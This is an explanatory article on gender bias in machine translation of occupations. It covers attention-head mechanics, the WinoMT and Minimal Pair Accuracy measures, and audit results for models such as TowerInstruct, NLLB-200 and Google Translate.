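# Gender bias in machine translation of occupations and pronouns, and the attention heads involved

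## How gender enters a translation and what an attention head does

Gender bias in machine translation is the tendency of translation systems to assign a person's gender from statistical patterns, usually choosing the masculine or the stereotypical gender, instead of using the information in the source text. The problem exists because languages mark gender in different places. English marks it mainly in pronouns such as "he" and "she". In Italian, French, Spanish and German, every noun belongs to a grammatical gender class, and articles and many adjectives change form to match. A translator, human or machine, must therefore choose a gender for "pilot" in a sentence like "The pilot said she was tired", because the English word can refer to a man or a woman.

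| Language | The pilot is a man | The pilot is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | *Il pilota ha detto che era stanco* | *La pilota ha detto che era stanca* |
| French | *Le pilote a dit qu'il était fatigué* | *La pilote a dit qu'elle était fatiguée* |
| German | *Der Pilot sagte, er sei müde* | *Die Pilotin sagte, sie sei müde* |

In Italian and French, the word for the occupation is the same in both columns, and only the article shows the gender. *Donne al lavoro* (Robustelli, 2023), a note on Italian job titles, groups *pilota* with *idiota* and *patriota*, nouns of Greek origin whose singular ends in *-a* for both men and women. Their plurals differ by gender, as in masculine *piloti* and feminine *pilote*. French also has many nouns with the same singular form for both genders. The Académie française's *La féminisation des noms de métiers et de fonctions* gives *architecte*, *juge* and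 *comptable* (accountant) as examples, and notes that job titles ending in a silent *-e* lend themselves to this pattern. German changes the article and also adds the suffix *-in* for women. The Italian translation of *die Pilotin* has no equivalent suffix, and Larousse's *Pilotin* entry gives *pilota*, labelled feminine.

Many other nouns change with gender, such as Italian *il professore* and *la professoressa*. A few noun phrases don't show gender at all. French *l'artiste*, for example, can refer to a man or a woman, because the article loses its vowel before another vowel.

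Because the article comes before the noun, a system that writes from left to right has in effect chosen the gender before it reaches the noun. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, found that the article and noun agree in 97% to 100% of cases in the output of current translation models. They left German out of their experiments on articles because a German article can be ambiguous. For example, *der* is masculine when the pilot is the subject, but feminine in *mit der Pilotin* ("with the pilot").

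### When the source settles the gender, and when it does not

In "The pilot said she was tired", the pronoun shows that the pilot is a woman, so the masculine *il pilota* is an error in an Italian translation. Tests on such sentences have found gender errors in every system examined so far, more often with "she" than with "he".

"The pilot landed" doesn't indicate the pilot's gender, but Italian still requires an article, and either the masculine or the feminine would be correct. German and Spanish have long favoured the masculine by convention for a person of unknown sex, so a human translator might well use it too, and one masculine translation proves little about a system. The proportion of masculine translations over many sentences is more informative. To measure it, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, rewrote a standard test set with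 "they" in place of "he" and "she", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair." They score no answer as correct for these sentences and record only the proportions of masculine and feminine forms. The measure treats "they" as giving no information about gender, which leaves aside its use as a non-binary person's pronoun.

Translating from Turkish into English reverses the problem. The Turkish pronoun *o* means "he", "she" or "it", so a system that translates *O bir pilot* has to write "He is a pilot" or "She is a pilot", unless it uses "they". Finnish *hän* poses the same difficulty. The word for the occupation needs no gender in the source language or in English, so any bias shows in the English pronoun. A system's translations of Turkish sentences therefore show which gender it associates with an occupation, but not how well it uses a source pronoun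 that does carry gender.

Sentences that name two people raise the separate question of whom the pronoun refers to. One sentence in the test set is "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room." Grammatically, "he" could be either person, but the context suggests the housekeeper, since the cook seems to have made the soup in return for the help. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) includes a ChatGPT translation that renders "the housekeeper" as the feminine *la governante*. Italian usually drops subject pronouns, and the rest of the clause, *ha aiutato a pulire la stanza*, shows no gender, so an Italian reader cannot tell that the housekeeper was a man.

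Two failures could produce that output. The model may have connected "he" with the cook, or it may have connected "he" with the housekeeper but still followed its association between housekeepers and women. One translation is not enough to determine which happened. Even the pilot sentence is ambiguous in principle, since "she" could be a colleague mentioned earlier, though someone reading the sentence on its own will take "she" to be the pilot.

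### From scores to words

A translation model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Where only *il* and *la* are serious candidates, the result depends on the difference between their two logits, here *z*(il) and *z*(la):

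P(la) = 1 / (1 + e^(z(il) − z(la)))

Equal logits give each article 50%. A lead of 1 gives the leader 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

Many systems output the most probable token at each step. A model that gives *il* a probability of 55% will therefore write *il* every time it translates the sentence, so a mild preference in the model becomes a uniform one in the output. The chosen token then becomes part of the input for the next step. After *la*, a feminine noun or adjective is the likely continuation, which helps explain why article and noun agree so reliably.

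### Inside an attention head

Nearly all current translation systems are transformers, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers, 512 in the original model) for each token position and revises it layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Information about gender from the word "she" can therefore influence the article only by passing through at least one attention head.

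A head starts by computing three vectors for each position, and obtains them by multiplying the position's current vector by three matrices that the model learned in training. They have the names query, key and value. Roughly, the query describes what kind of information would be useful at this position, the key describes what kind a position has available, and the value is the content that moves if the two match. The head then goes through these steps for the position it is updating:

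1. It takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it can reach, which gives one score per position.
2. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors.
3. It applies softmax to the scores, which yields attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation fits in one line:

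Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Dividing by √d offsets the tendency of vectors with more components to produce larger scores. If the components of two vectors are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push softmax into a region where it barely responds to small changes, which makes training difficult. Their heads used d = 64, so they divided the scores by 8.

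An attention weight can be interpreted only relative to the number of positions that share the total. In a thirteen-word sentence, an even spread would give each word 1/13, or about 0.08. Manna and colleagues used this as the baseline above which a head's weight on a pronoun is of interest.

Each layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. Several heads can draw on different words at once, whereas a single head has to blend everything relevant into one weighted average. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. TowerInstruct, a language model with further training for translation, has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

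An attention layer is usually described as joining the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, showed that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results to the position's vector. The paper calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's own vector, and every head and feed-forward block adds something to it. An experimenter can therefore remove one head's addition by setting its output to zero, leaving the other heads in the same layer unchanged.

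Their analysis also distinguishes the queries and keys, which set how much weight a head gives each token, from the value and output matrices, which determine what information it moves. A high weight on "she" therefore doesn't show whether the head copies the feminine gender, the fact that the pronoun is singular, or very little at all.

At the last layer the model multiplies the running vector by a final matrix to get the logits. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the logits are therefore a sum with one term for every head, one for every feed-forward block and one for the token's initial vector. Transformers also rescale the vector along the way, so the sum is exact only if one treats that rescaling as fixed. A preference for *il* over *la* could come from any of these terms, or from many small ones together.

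### Why the position of the pronoun matters

In the pilot sentence, as in the example with the cook, the pronoun comes after the occupation. How a model can handle this order depends on its architecture.

In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder processes the source sentence and the decoder writes the translation. Each position in the encoder can draw on every other, to the left or to the right, so the vector for "pilot" can carry information about gender from a "she" two words later. The decoder's heads draw on the words it has already written and, through cross-attention, on the encoder's vectors. By the time the decoder needs an article for "pilot", the source vector for that word may already indicate that the pilot is a woman.

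Manna and colleagues used word order to decide where to look in such models. They argue that the decoder cannot get the gender by attending to its own earlier output, because it produces the article before it translates the pronoun, and so they concentrate on the encoder. But the gender need not pass through the vector for "pilot". A cross-attention head in the decoder could collect it directly from "she", and they examined those heads too.

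A decoder-only model, the kind behind most chatbots, has no separate encoder and processes the instruction, the English sentence and the translation so far as one continuous text. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, because the model sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. The vector for "pilot" in the English sentence is therefore the same whether "he" or "she" follows, and training cannot change this.

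The model has to retrieve the gender later, when it writes the article, and by then the entire English sentence precedes it. Each token is predicted at the position just before it, so if a translation opens with *il* or *la*, the model predicts the article at the end of the prompt. A head at that position can attend directly to "she", or to "was" or "tired", which come after "she" and may have picked up its gender in an earlier layer. A search for heads with high weight on the pronoun would miss this indirect route, a limitation that Manna and colleagues acknowledge in their own search.

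Word order can also help. In "When she was tired, the pilot rested", the pronoun comes first, so even a decoder-only model can include its gender in the vector for "pilot". Repeating the input has a similar effect, because every word in the second copy has the complete first copy to its left. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) applies repetition to labelling words in a text and finds that models need further training to make full use of it. Those experiments do not test whether repetition would improve gender in translation.

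Translation systems use both architectures. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, still describes the encoder-decoder as standard for translation but notes that decoder-only models are increasingly replacing it. Manna and colleagues describe the current state of the art as predominantly decoder-only. To observe attention heads transferring gender, a researcher has to look at the word "pilot" in an encoder, but at the step where the model generates the article in a decoder-only model.

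### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a decoder-only model is about to write the first word of the Italian translation of "The pilot said she was tired". The logits below are invented, and for simplicity *il* and *la* are the only candidates.

Without one particular head's contribution, the rest of the model gives *il* a lead of 1.5 logits over *la*. By the formula above, *il* would then have a probability of 82% and *la* 18%, and the model would write the wrong article.

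The example now adds the head, which places an attention weight of 0.19 on "she". This figure is realistic, since Manna and colleagues measured that average weight on feminine pronouns in one head of TowerInstruct. If the value that the head copies from "she" is worth 12 logits in favour of *la* at full weight, it adds 0.19 × 12 = 2.28 logits here. The lead of *il* becomes a deficit of 0.78, *la* rises to 69%, and the model writes *la pilota*. Setting the head's output to zero returns *il* to 82%.

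The head changes the output only if its weight on the pronoun exceeds 0.125. Below that, it pushes in the right direction but adds less than 1.5 logits, so the output stays masculine. The same real head gave the pronoun a weight of only 0.04 when the model was translating the person the pronoun did not refer to. In the toy model, that weight would add 0.48 logits and leave *il* at 73%.

Real models rarely depend on just one head. If two heads share the work and each adds 1.14 logits, the model still gives *la* 69%. Switching off either one puts *il* ahead with 59%, and switching off both returns *il* to 82%. If instead three heads each add 2.28 logits, removing any one of them leaves the article unchanged, and an experimenter who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. A head in a middle layer also has effects that this arithmetic omits, because later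 heads and feed-forward blocks use its output.

With "he" in the sentence, *il* is already ahead before the head contributes anything. A head that responded only to "she" would add nothing here, so switching it off would change nothing. The example assumes this masculine lead of 1.5 logits. With "she" in the sentence, switching the head off makes that lead visible again, but the head did not create it. The lead could come from any of the other terms in the sum.

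## Tests in which a pronoun settles the gender

To find out how often machine translation systems choose the wrong gender, researchers have them translate many English sentences in which a pronoun identifies someone as a man or a woman, then check the gender of the translated occupation. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a widely used collection of such sentences.

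### How WinoMT works

WinoMT combines two older English test sets, Winogender (720 sentences) and WinoBias (3,168 sentences). Both test coreference resolution, which means working out which person or thing a word such as "she" refers to. Each sentence mentions people by their occupations or roles and contains a pronoun for one of them. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," for example, "she" is the developer. Of the 3,888 sentences, slightly more than 1,820 are about a man, about as many are about a woman, and 240 are neutral.

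The WinoBias sentences form two sets of 1,584. In the pro-stereotypical set, the pronoun matches the gender of most people in the occupation, according to US labour statistics. In the anti-stereotypical set, it does not. Women made up 87.7% of US housekeepers in 2024, so a sentence that refers to a housekeeper as "she" belongs in the first set and one that uses "he" in the second. The remaining 720 sentences belong to neither set, according to the breakdown in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues, 2020).

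The scoring is automatic and needs no human translation for comparison. A program called fast_align matches the English words with those in the translation to find the translation of "developer". A morphological analyser, which reads grammatical features from word forms, then determines whether that word is masculine or feminine. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which this gender matches the pronoun's.

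Stanovsky and colleagues asked native speakers to label a sample of the translations by hand. The automatic labels matched the speakers' labels in 87% of cases on average, while the speakers agreed with one another in 90%. Some disagreements come from ambiguities in the languages. In Hebrew, for example, the masculine and feminine words for "baker" are spelled identically unless the writer adds vowel marks.

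Sometimes the analyser finds no gender. The translation may be incoherent, fast_align may have matched the wrong words, or the analyser may not recognise the form. Manna and colleagues reported in March 2026 that this happened in 9.4% to 12.8% of the Italian translations by three language models. The scoring counts all these cases as errors, but Manna and colleagues note that their main conclusions would hold even if all of them were correct translations.

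The first WinoMT results, from 2019, are now mainly of historical interest. Accuracy ranged from 28.9% for SYSTRAN in Ukrainian to 74.1% for Microsoft Translator in German. In Italian, SYSTRAN, Microsoft Translator, Google Translate and Amazon Translate all scored below 43%. All four did better on pro-stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones.

Google Translate was given the sentence "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen." Its Spanish translation used *ella* ("she") in the second half but wrongly called the baker *el panadero*, the masculine form. When Stanovsky and colleagues changed "baker" to "pretty baker", it wrote the feminine *la panadera*. Adding "pretty" to the women and "handsome" to the men throughout the test raised its Spanish accuracy from 53.1% to 63.5%. The system could therefore produce the feminine form, and sometimes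 did so only when a stereotyped adjective was added beside the noun.

Stanovsky and colleagues also warned that constructed sentences might introduce their own biases, and that a test set this size would probably be easy to overfit. WinoMT has been public since 2019, so a high score on it is weaker evidence of how well a system handles ordinary text than the same score on fresh, natural sentences would be.

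### Sentences that leave no doubt

A wrong gender on WinoMT can mean that the system connected the pronoun with the wrong person. Human readers agree on the right person only about 95% of the time, because they have to rely on general knowledge. *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender* (Renduchintala and Williams, 2022) removes this source of error by using sentences such as "My nurse is a good father", in which the grammar allows only one reading.

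The test sentences come from a small grammar with 82 rules, which combines occupations with words that fix the person's gender, such as the pronoun "herself" or the family term "sister". The largest version of the test has 1,800,006 sentences. Four encoder-decoder models translated the sentences into up to 20 languages, and a scoring program much like WinoMT's sorted the results into correct, wrong and inconclusive.

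Even the strongest model overall, a 1.2-billion-parameter version of M2M-100, gave the occupation the correct gender in only 74% of sentences in Portuguese, 73% in German, 53% in Italian and 44% in Urdu. In Italian, 25% were wrong and 22% were inconclusive, so the model was right in about two-thirds of the sentences the program could score.

These scores measure only whether a translation gets the gender right. For example, *Mi hermana es carpenteria* counts as a correct translation of "My sister is a carpenter." The last word looks feminine, but the Spanish word for a female carpenter is *carpintera*.

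Stereotypes lowered accuracy more for women than for men. In German, with masculine words such as "father", M2M-100's accuracy was 13 points lower for occupations associated with women than for those associated with men. With feminine words such as "mother", it was 31 points lower for occupations associated with men than for those associated with women. The drop was larger for feminine words in all 20 languages, although in Hindi and Urdu both differences were within 2 points of zero.

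Renduchintala and Williams also invented occupations, such as "nurson" and "plumbervist", to separate stereotypes about particular jobs from a general preference for the masculine. M2M-100 still did better when the person was a man. A model cannot have learned from its training data that plumbervists are men, so this result favours a general masculine default. The evidence is imperfect, since "plumbervist" resembles "plumber" and a model that splits words into pieces may process the two similarly.

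They had also expected better results when the gendered word came first, as in "He works as an engineer", because the decoder could then use its own translation of "he". They saw no noticeable difference when it came last, as in "That engineer is my sister". The order may have mattered so little because M2M-100 is an encoder-decoder model, and the result may not carry over to decoder-only models.

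### Why accuracy can mislead

A model can get the gender right without using the pronoun. It will do so for every man in the test if it always writes the masculine, and for every female housekeeper if it always follows the stereotype.

In 2025, Manna and colleagues proposed a stricter measure called Minimal Pair Accuracy, or MPA. A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ only in the pronoun:

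- The analyst consulted with the librarian because **she** knows a lot about books.
- The analyst consulted with the librarian because **he** knows a lot about books.

The pair counts as correct only if the first translation has the feminine *la bibliotecaria* and the second the masculine *il bibliotecario*. With the pro- and anti-stereotypical sets matched up in this way, the test has 1,582 pairs, and the measure is a simple proportion:

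MPA = pairs with both translations correct / all pairs

The table shows what four simple strategies would score if the analyser made no mistakes.

| Strategy | Accuracy, pro-stereotypical | Accuracy, anti-stereotypical | MPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Always the stereotype | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin toss for each sentence | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always follows the pronoun | 100% | 100% | 100% |

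The first three strategies all have an average accuracy of 50%, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. On MPA, a fixed choice scores zero and random guessing scores 25% on average. A score below 25% therefore suggests that a model usually keeps the same gender for a noun whichever pronoun follows.

The overall accuracy figures that Manna and colleagues report for all 3,888 WinoMT sentences are consistent with their masculine and feminine figures only if none of the 240 neutral sentences counts as correct. Under that scoring, a perfect model would score about 94%, and one that always used the masculine would score 47%.

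MPA shows whether the pronoun changes the translation, but not what the model would write without it. For that, Manna and colleagues added a second measure in March 2026, called Prior Bias, which they compute from their "they" sentences:

Masculine prior = masculine forms / (masculine forms + feminine forms)

Prior Bias excludes translations with no detected gender, whereas MPA counts any pair containing one as incorrect. Both measures include only two genders, so neither can assess translations that deliberately avoid gender.

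### Results for English to Italian

Manna and colleagues applied MPA first to three encoder-decoder models, OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART, and then to three decoder-only models with 7 billion parameters each. The first of these, Llama2, is a general language model. TowerBase is Llama2 after further training on text in several languages, including translated text. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which is training on examples of tasks, here mostly translation, paired with good answers.

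| Model | Accuracy, masculine | Accuracy, feminine | MPA | Masculine prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 70.1% | 20.6% | 6.1% | not measured |
| NLLB-200 | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% | not measured |
| mBART | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% | not measured |
| Llama2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

OPUS-MT, Llama2 and TowerBase all have an MPA well below the 25% expected from choosing genders at random. OPUS-MT is the clearest example of how accuracy can make a model look better than it is. Averaged over the pro- and anti-stereotypical sets, it wrote the correct feminine form in about 22% of the sentences with "she", but it translated both sentences correctly in only 6.1% of the pairs. For roughly seven in ten of its correct feminines, it got the matching "he" sentence wrong, and it probably chose many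 of those feminines because of the noun, regardless of the pronoun. For mBART, the proportion was only about one in five.

Occupations associated with women accounted for 82% of OPUS-MT's correct pairs and 62% of mBART's. All three encoder-decoder models translated the librarian pair correctly, but none wrote *la meccanica* for a female mechanic, a job in which women made up 3.2% of the US workforce in 2024. These results are consistent with both a masculine default and occupational stereotypes influencing the output, since a male librarian goes against the stereotype but matches the default, while a female mechanic goes against both. *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models* (Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica, 2026) also found that the bias of OPUS-MT and mBART was particularly strong for women in occupations associated with men.

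The decoder-only models are newer and much larger, but as a group they did not do better. The tested version of NLLB-200, with 600 million parameters, had more than twice the MPA of Llama2. TowerBase is reported to translate better than Llama2 in general, but it used the pronoun no better. Instruction tuning did improve results, raising feminine accuracy to 52.0%. For women in occupations associated with men, accuracy rose from 8.4% in TowerBase to 40.9% in TowerInstruct.

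Masculine accuracy fell at the same time, from 80.8% in Llama2 to 72.9% in TowerInstruct. Most of the loss was for men in occupations associated with women, for whom accuracy dropped by 12 points, compared with 4 points for men in occupations associated with men. Manna and colleagues describe the change as a redistribution of accuracy. But MPA almost tripled, so the pronoun must have had more influence on the output. A weaker preference for the masculine alone would have replaced errors about women with errors about men, with little gain in MPA. Part of the masculine loss may also be an artefact of the scoring, because the share of translations with no detected gender rose from 9.4% to 12.8%.

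### Better use of the pronoun, with or without a weaker prior

TowerInstruct had both a higher MPA and a weaker masculine prior than the models before it. In March 2026, Manna and colleagues associated instruction tuning with both improvements and described it as a promising way to reduce bias. They tested only one series of models and one target language, which is too few to establish whether the two improvements always occur together.

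In November 2026, Manna and colleagues extended the test to Spanish, French and German and to a second family of models. They tested Gemma2, a general language model, at 9 billion parameters, along with GemmaX2 and TowerPlus, two versions of it trained further for translation. The first four columns of figures show MPA.

| Model | Italian | Spanish | French | German | Masculine prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
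| Llama2 | 12.9% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 81.4% to 87.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 33.3% | 43.6% | 37.9% | 46.5% | 73.3% to 77.7% |
| Gemma2 | 10.2% | 20.4% | 10.4% | 23.9% | 83.7% to 87.4% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2% | 72.2% | 55.8% | 68.1% | 69.1% to 78.1% |
| TowerPlus | 64.3% | 87.0% | 70.5% | 79.9% | 89.1% to 92.8% |

Training for translation raised MPA in every language and both families. It also evened out the difference between occupations. In the general models, 72% to 87% of the correct pairs involved occupations associated with women, compared with 44% to 58% in the models tuned for translation.

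The masculine prior followed no such pattern. GemmaX2 and TowerPlus both started from Gemma2, whose masculine prior in Italian was 85.7%. The prior fell to 78.1% in GemmaX2, as the March results would suggest, but rose to 89.1% in TowerPlus, even though TowerPlus made much better use of the pronoun. TowerPlus had its highest MPA, 87.0%, in Spanish, where its masculine prior was also strongest, at 92.8%.

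The March and November results are compatible because the two measures apply to different conditions. Prior Bias describes what a model writes when the pronoun gives no gender, while MPA describes how the translation responds when the pronoun does give one. In terms of the logits in the earlier example, *il* can keep or even extend its lead over *la* when the pronoun gives no gender, as long as "she" adds enough in favour of *la* to overcome that lead. Training can therefore teach a model to override its masculine default without weakening it. The ablation experiments in the November paper fit this account, since switching off a few attention heads mostly turned feminine articles into masculine ones. Why the prior fell in GemmaX2 and rose in TowerPlus remains unexplained, and Manna and colleagues said in March that they did not know which aspects of instruction tuning caused the improvement.

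A strong masculine prior matters to someone translating text that leaves the gender open, though it is not an error in itself. Judging by the "they" sentences, TowerPlus would translate the person in such text as a man about nine times out of ten, even though it was the best of the five models when a pronoun settled the gender.

Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. For TowerInstruct in Italian, the March paper gives an MPA of 36.7% and the November paper gives 33.3%. Every model scored lowest in Italian, which could be due to the models, the vocabulary or the scoring program. Italian was also among the languages with the most inconclusive results in the test by Renduchintala and Williams, although they used a different analyser. All four target languages are fairly closely related, so the results may not hold for languages that mark gender in very different ways.

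### Commercial models

The leading commercial models of 2026 seem to have no published MPA scores. Manna and colleagues tested open models, whose internal workings they could examine, and used only versions with 7 and 9 billion parameters because their computing power was limited. They point out that the models tuned for translation perform about as well as leading closed systems on standard translation benchmarks. But TowerBase's results show that a model can translate better in general without handling gender better, so that comparison doesn't reliably predict how a commercial model would score on minimal pairs.

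They give one example from ChatGPT. On July 26, 2026, it translated two versions of the sentence about the cook and the housekeeper, one with "he" and one with "she", and used the feminine *la governante* in both. The pair therefore counts as incorrect. ChatGPT had made the same mistake with the "he" sentence in March 2025. In September 2025 it again used the feminine for a male housekeeper, and it used the masculine *il contadino* for a female farmer.

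These are selected examples, so they don't show how often ChatGPT makes such errors. "Housekeeper" is also an awkward test in Italian, because the expected masculine form, *il governante*, usually means a man who governs a country. A good translator would probably look for another word. The error with "farmer" is clearer, because *la contadina* is an ordinary Italian word.

The closest systematic evidence on a commercial model is older and uses German source sentences. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) adapted WinoMT to German and compared several systems, whose accuracy ranged from 37.0% to 95.8% depending on the system and the target language. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate in every language pair. On average, it performed 2.4 points better on men than on women, compared with 11.9 points across all the systems. German nouns often show the person's gender, as *Pilot* and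 *Pilotin* do, so gender may be easier to identify in German than in English, where a model has to connect "pilot" with a later "she".

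## Sentences that leave the gender open, and checks of public translation systems

When the source doesn't indicate gender, French *l'acteur* and *l'actrice* are equally acceptable translations of "the actor". In *Assumed Identities*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) therefore count how often each form appears across many translations instead of judging translations individually.

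The count needs a standard of comparison. One option is an even split between masculine and feminine, and another is the proportion of men and women who actually do the job. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues allow for both in a measure called GRAPE:

GRAPE = (observed share − reference share) / reference share

Suppose a system uses the masculine in 90% of its translations of some occupation. Its masculine score is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8 against an even split. If men hold 30% of those jobs, the score against the workforce is 2.0, so the masculine share of the translations is three times men's share of the jobs. The lowest possible score is −1, but the highest depends on the reference. It is 1 for an even split and 9 for an occupation in which one worker in ten is a man, so a very high score may partly reflect how few men do the job.

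Counting masculine and feminine forms is also useful only if the target language offers a choice between them. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) cites a study of 394 Icelandic occupation terms, of which 381 were masculine. These masculine terms are grammatically correct for both women and men, so a high masculine count in Icelandic would mostly reflect the vocabulary rather than the translation system.

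### Early audits of public services

Translating into English avoids that problem, because "he" and "she" refer to the person and do not depend on a noun's grammar. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) used this to test Google Translate. They put each of 1,019 occupations from US labour statistics into a short sentence, such as Hungarian *ő egy mérnök* ("he or she is an engineer"), in 12 languages that can leave the person's gender open.

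In April 2018, Google Translate's English translations used a male pronoun in 58.9% of cases, a female one in 11.8% and a neutral one in 15.9%. In the rest, the researchers could not identify a pronoun. For jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the female share was 4.2%. Results varied widely by source language. The female share was 34.3% from Hungarian, 2.7% from Turkish and zero from Japanese. More than half of the translations from Basque were neutral.

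Prates and colleagues had left out Korean, which Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019) covered in *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*. They made 4,236 sentences from 735 occupations and 324 positive or negative descriptions of a person. Each occupation or description appeared in four versions, with a formal or informal expression for the person and with or without a polite ending. They tested Google Translate and two Korean services, Naver Papago and Kakao.

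Their index uses the shares of translations that are female (*p*w), male (*p*m) and neutral (*p*n):

P = √(*p*w × *p*m + *p*n)

A system scores 1 if it always stays neutral, 0.5 if it splits evenly between "he" and "she", and 0 if it always chooses the same gender. Google Translate translated 6.9% of the occupation sentences as female, 0.06% as neutral and the rest as male, so its score for them was √(0.069 × 0.930 + 0.0006), or about 0.25. The overall score is the average over seven overlapping groups of sentences, such as the formal ones and the ones about occupations. Google Translate scored 0.30 overall, Papago 0.25 and Kakao 0.12.

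Cho and colleagues recognised a weakness in the index, which could give a score of 0.5 both to a system that used "she" for every nurse and "he" for every engineer and to one that chose pronouns at random. They therefore also read the translations, and concluded that stereotypes explained part of Google Translate's better score, since it used "she" mainly for jobs such as hairdresser and fashion designer. Papago often used "she" for engineers and researchers, which they took as a sign that its developers had adjusted it.

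Formality affected the translations more than they expected. Google Translate chose a female form in 20.3% of sentences with the informal Korean word for the person, but in none of the 2,118 sentences with the formal expression. They suggest that formal writing, such as news and technical reports, more often associates occupations with men.

These figures describe systems that the companies have since changed, but the method is still in use.

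### Recent tests with ambiguous occupations

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues built GAMBIT, a much broader test with 9,805 English texts that cover all 436 of the most detailed groups in the international standard classification of occupations. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the texts, which range from single statements to short stories. Specialists in gender studies, social policy and sociology removed any that revealed the person's gender.

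Six systems translated the texts into French and Greek. Claude then identified the gender of each occupation in the translations, and a separate check found it more than 98% accurate at this task. The table shows the percentage of gendered translations that were masculine, calculated from the published GRAPE scores.

| System | French, all jobs | Greek, all jobs | French, stereotypically female jobs | Greek, stereotypically female jobs |
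|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, 600 million parameters | 96.0% | 95.5% | 53.5% | 57.0% |
| NLLB-200, 1.3 billion parameters | 83.0% | 79.0% | 40.5% | 57.0% |
| M2M100 | 97.0% | 97.5% | 71.0% | 67.0% |
| EuroLLM | 93.0% | 89.0% | 45.5% | 39.0% |
| Google Translate | 96.0% | 98.5% | 54.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 93.5% | 96.0% | 38.5% | 48.0% |

French and Greek writers also use the masculine for a person of unknown sex, so convention could account for much of the first two columns. It cannot account for the last two, because a system that followed the convention would use the masculine for midwives and nurses too, and all six mostly made them feminine. For jobs that people see as neutral, the systems used the masculine in 83.5% to 99.5% of cases, almost as often as for stereotypically male jobs. The systems default to the masculine except for a small group of occupations associated with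 women.

The systems also rarely varied the gender they gave an occupation. On average, 374 of the 436 occupations had the same gender in more than 80% of translations, and for 293 of them the gender never changed, whatever the text was about. A slight preference inside the model can be enough to produce such uniform output.

Claude wrote the texts, translated them as one of the six systems and judged all the translations. It was accurate in the separate check, so serious errors of judgement are unlikely, but texts written by one model may not represent what people ask a service to translate. The researchers had first searched more than 250,000 real texts for suitable examples and found them for only 43 of the 436 occupations.

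Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, found the same preference when translating from Basque. They translated WinoMT into Basque, whose pronouns don't show gender, so the sentences lost the cue that identifies a person's gender in English. Removing duplicates left 1,827 sentences. Fifteen systems translated these into Spanish, and fourteen of them also translated them into French. The systems included GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.2, Google Translate and three online services that specialise in Basque and neighbouring languages. All favoured the masculine in both target languages. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently made feminine.

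Both of these tests cover the words for occupations, but adjectives and participles can reveal gender too. Hackenbuchner and colleagues introduced GENDEROUS, a test set that includes adjectives, in 2025. According to Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, its handwritten sentences contain both occupations statistically associated with one gender and adjectives that change form for gender.

*ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) covers all references to people, not just occupations. A linguist marked each reference in English sentences from a corpus of recorded speech as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. Of the 1,559 marks, 909 were "ambiguous", many of them on words such as "I" and "you". The linguist then marked the gendered words in Italian translations by TowerInstruct and mBART.

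Many of the ambiguous references had no marked gender in the translations, because Italian usually drops subject pronouns and some adjectives have the same form for both genders. When gender was marked, TowerInstruct used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times (86% masculine), and mBART used the masculine 221 times and the feminine 29 times (88% masculine). Both percentages are somewhat higher than TowerInstruct's masculine prior on the "they" sentences of WinoMT, although the two sets of sentences are too different for a close comparison.

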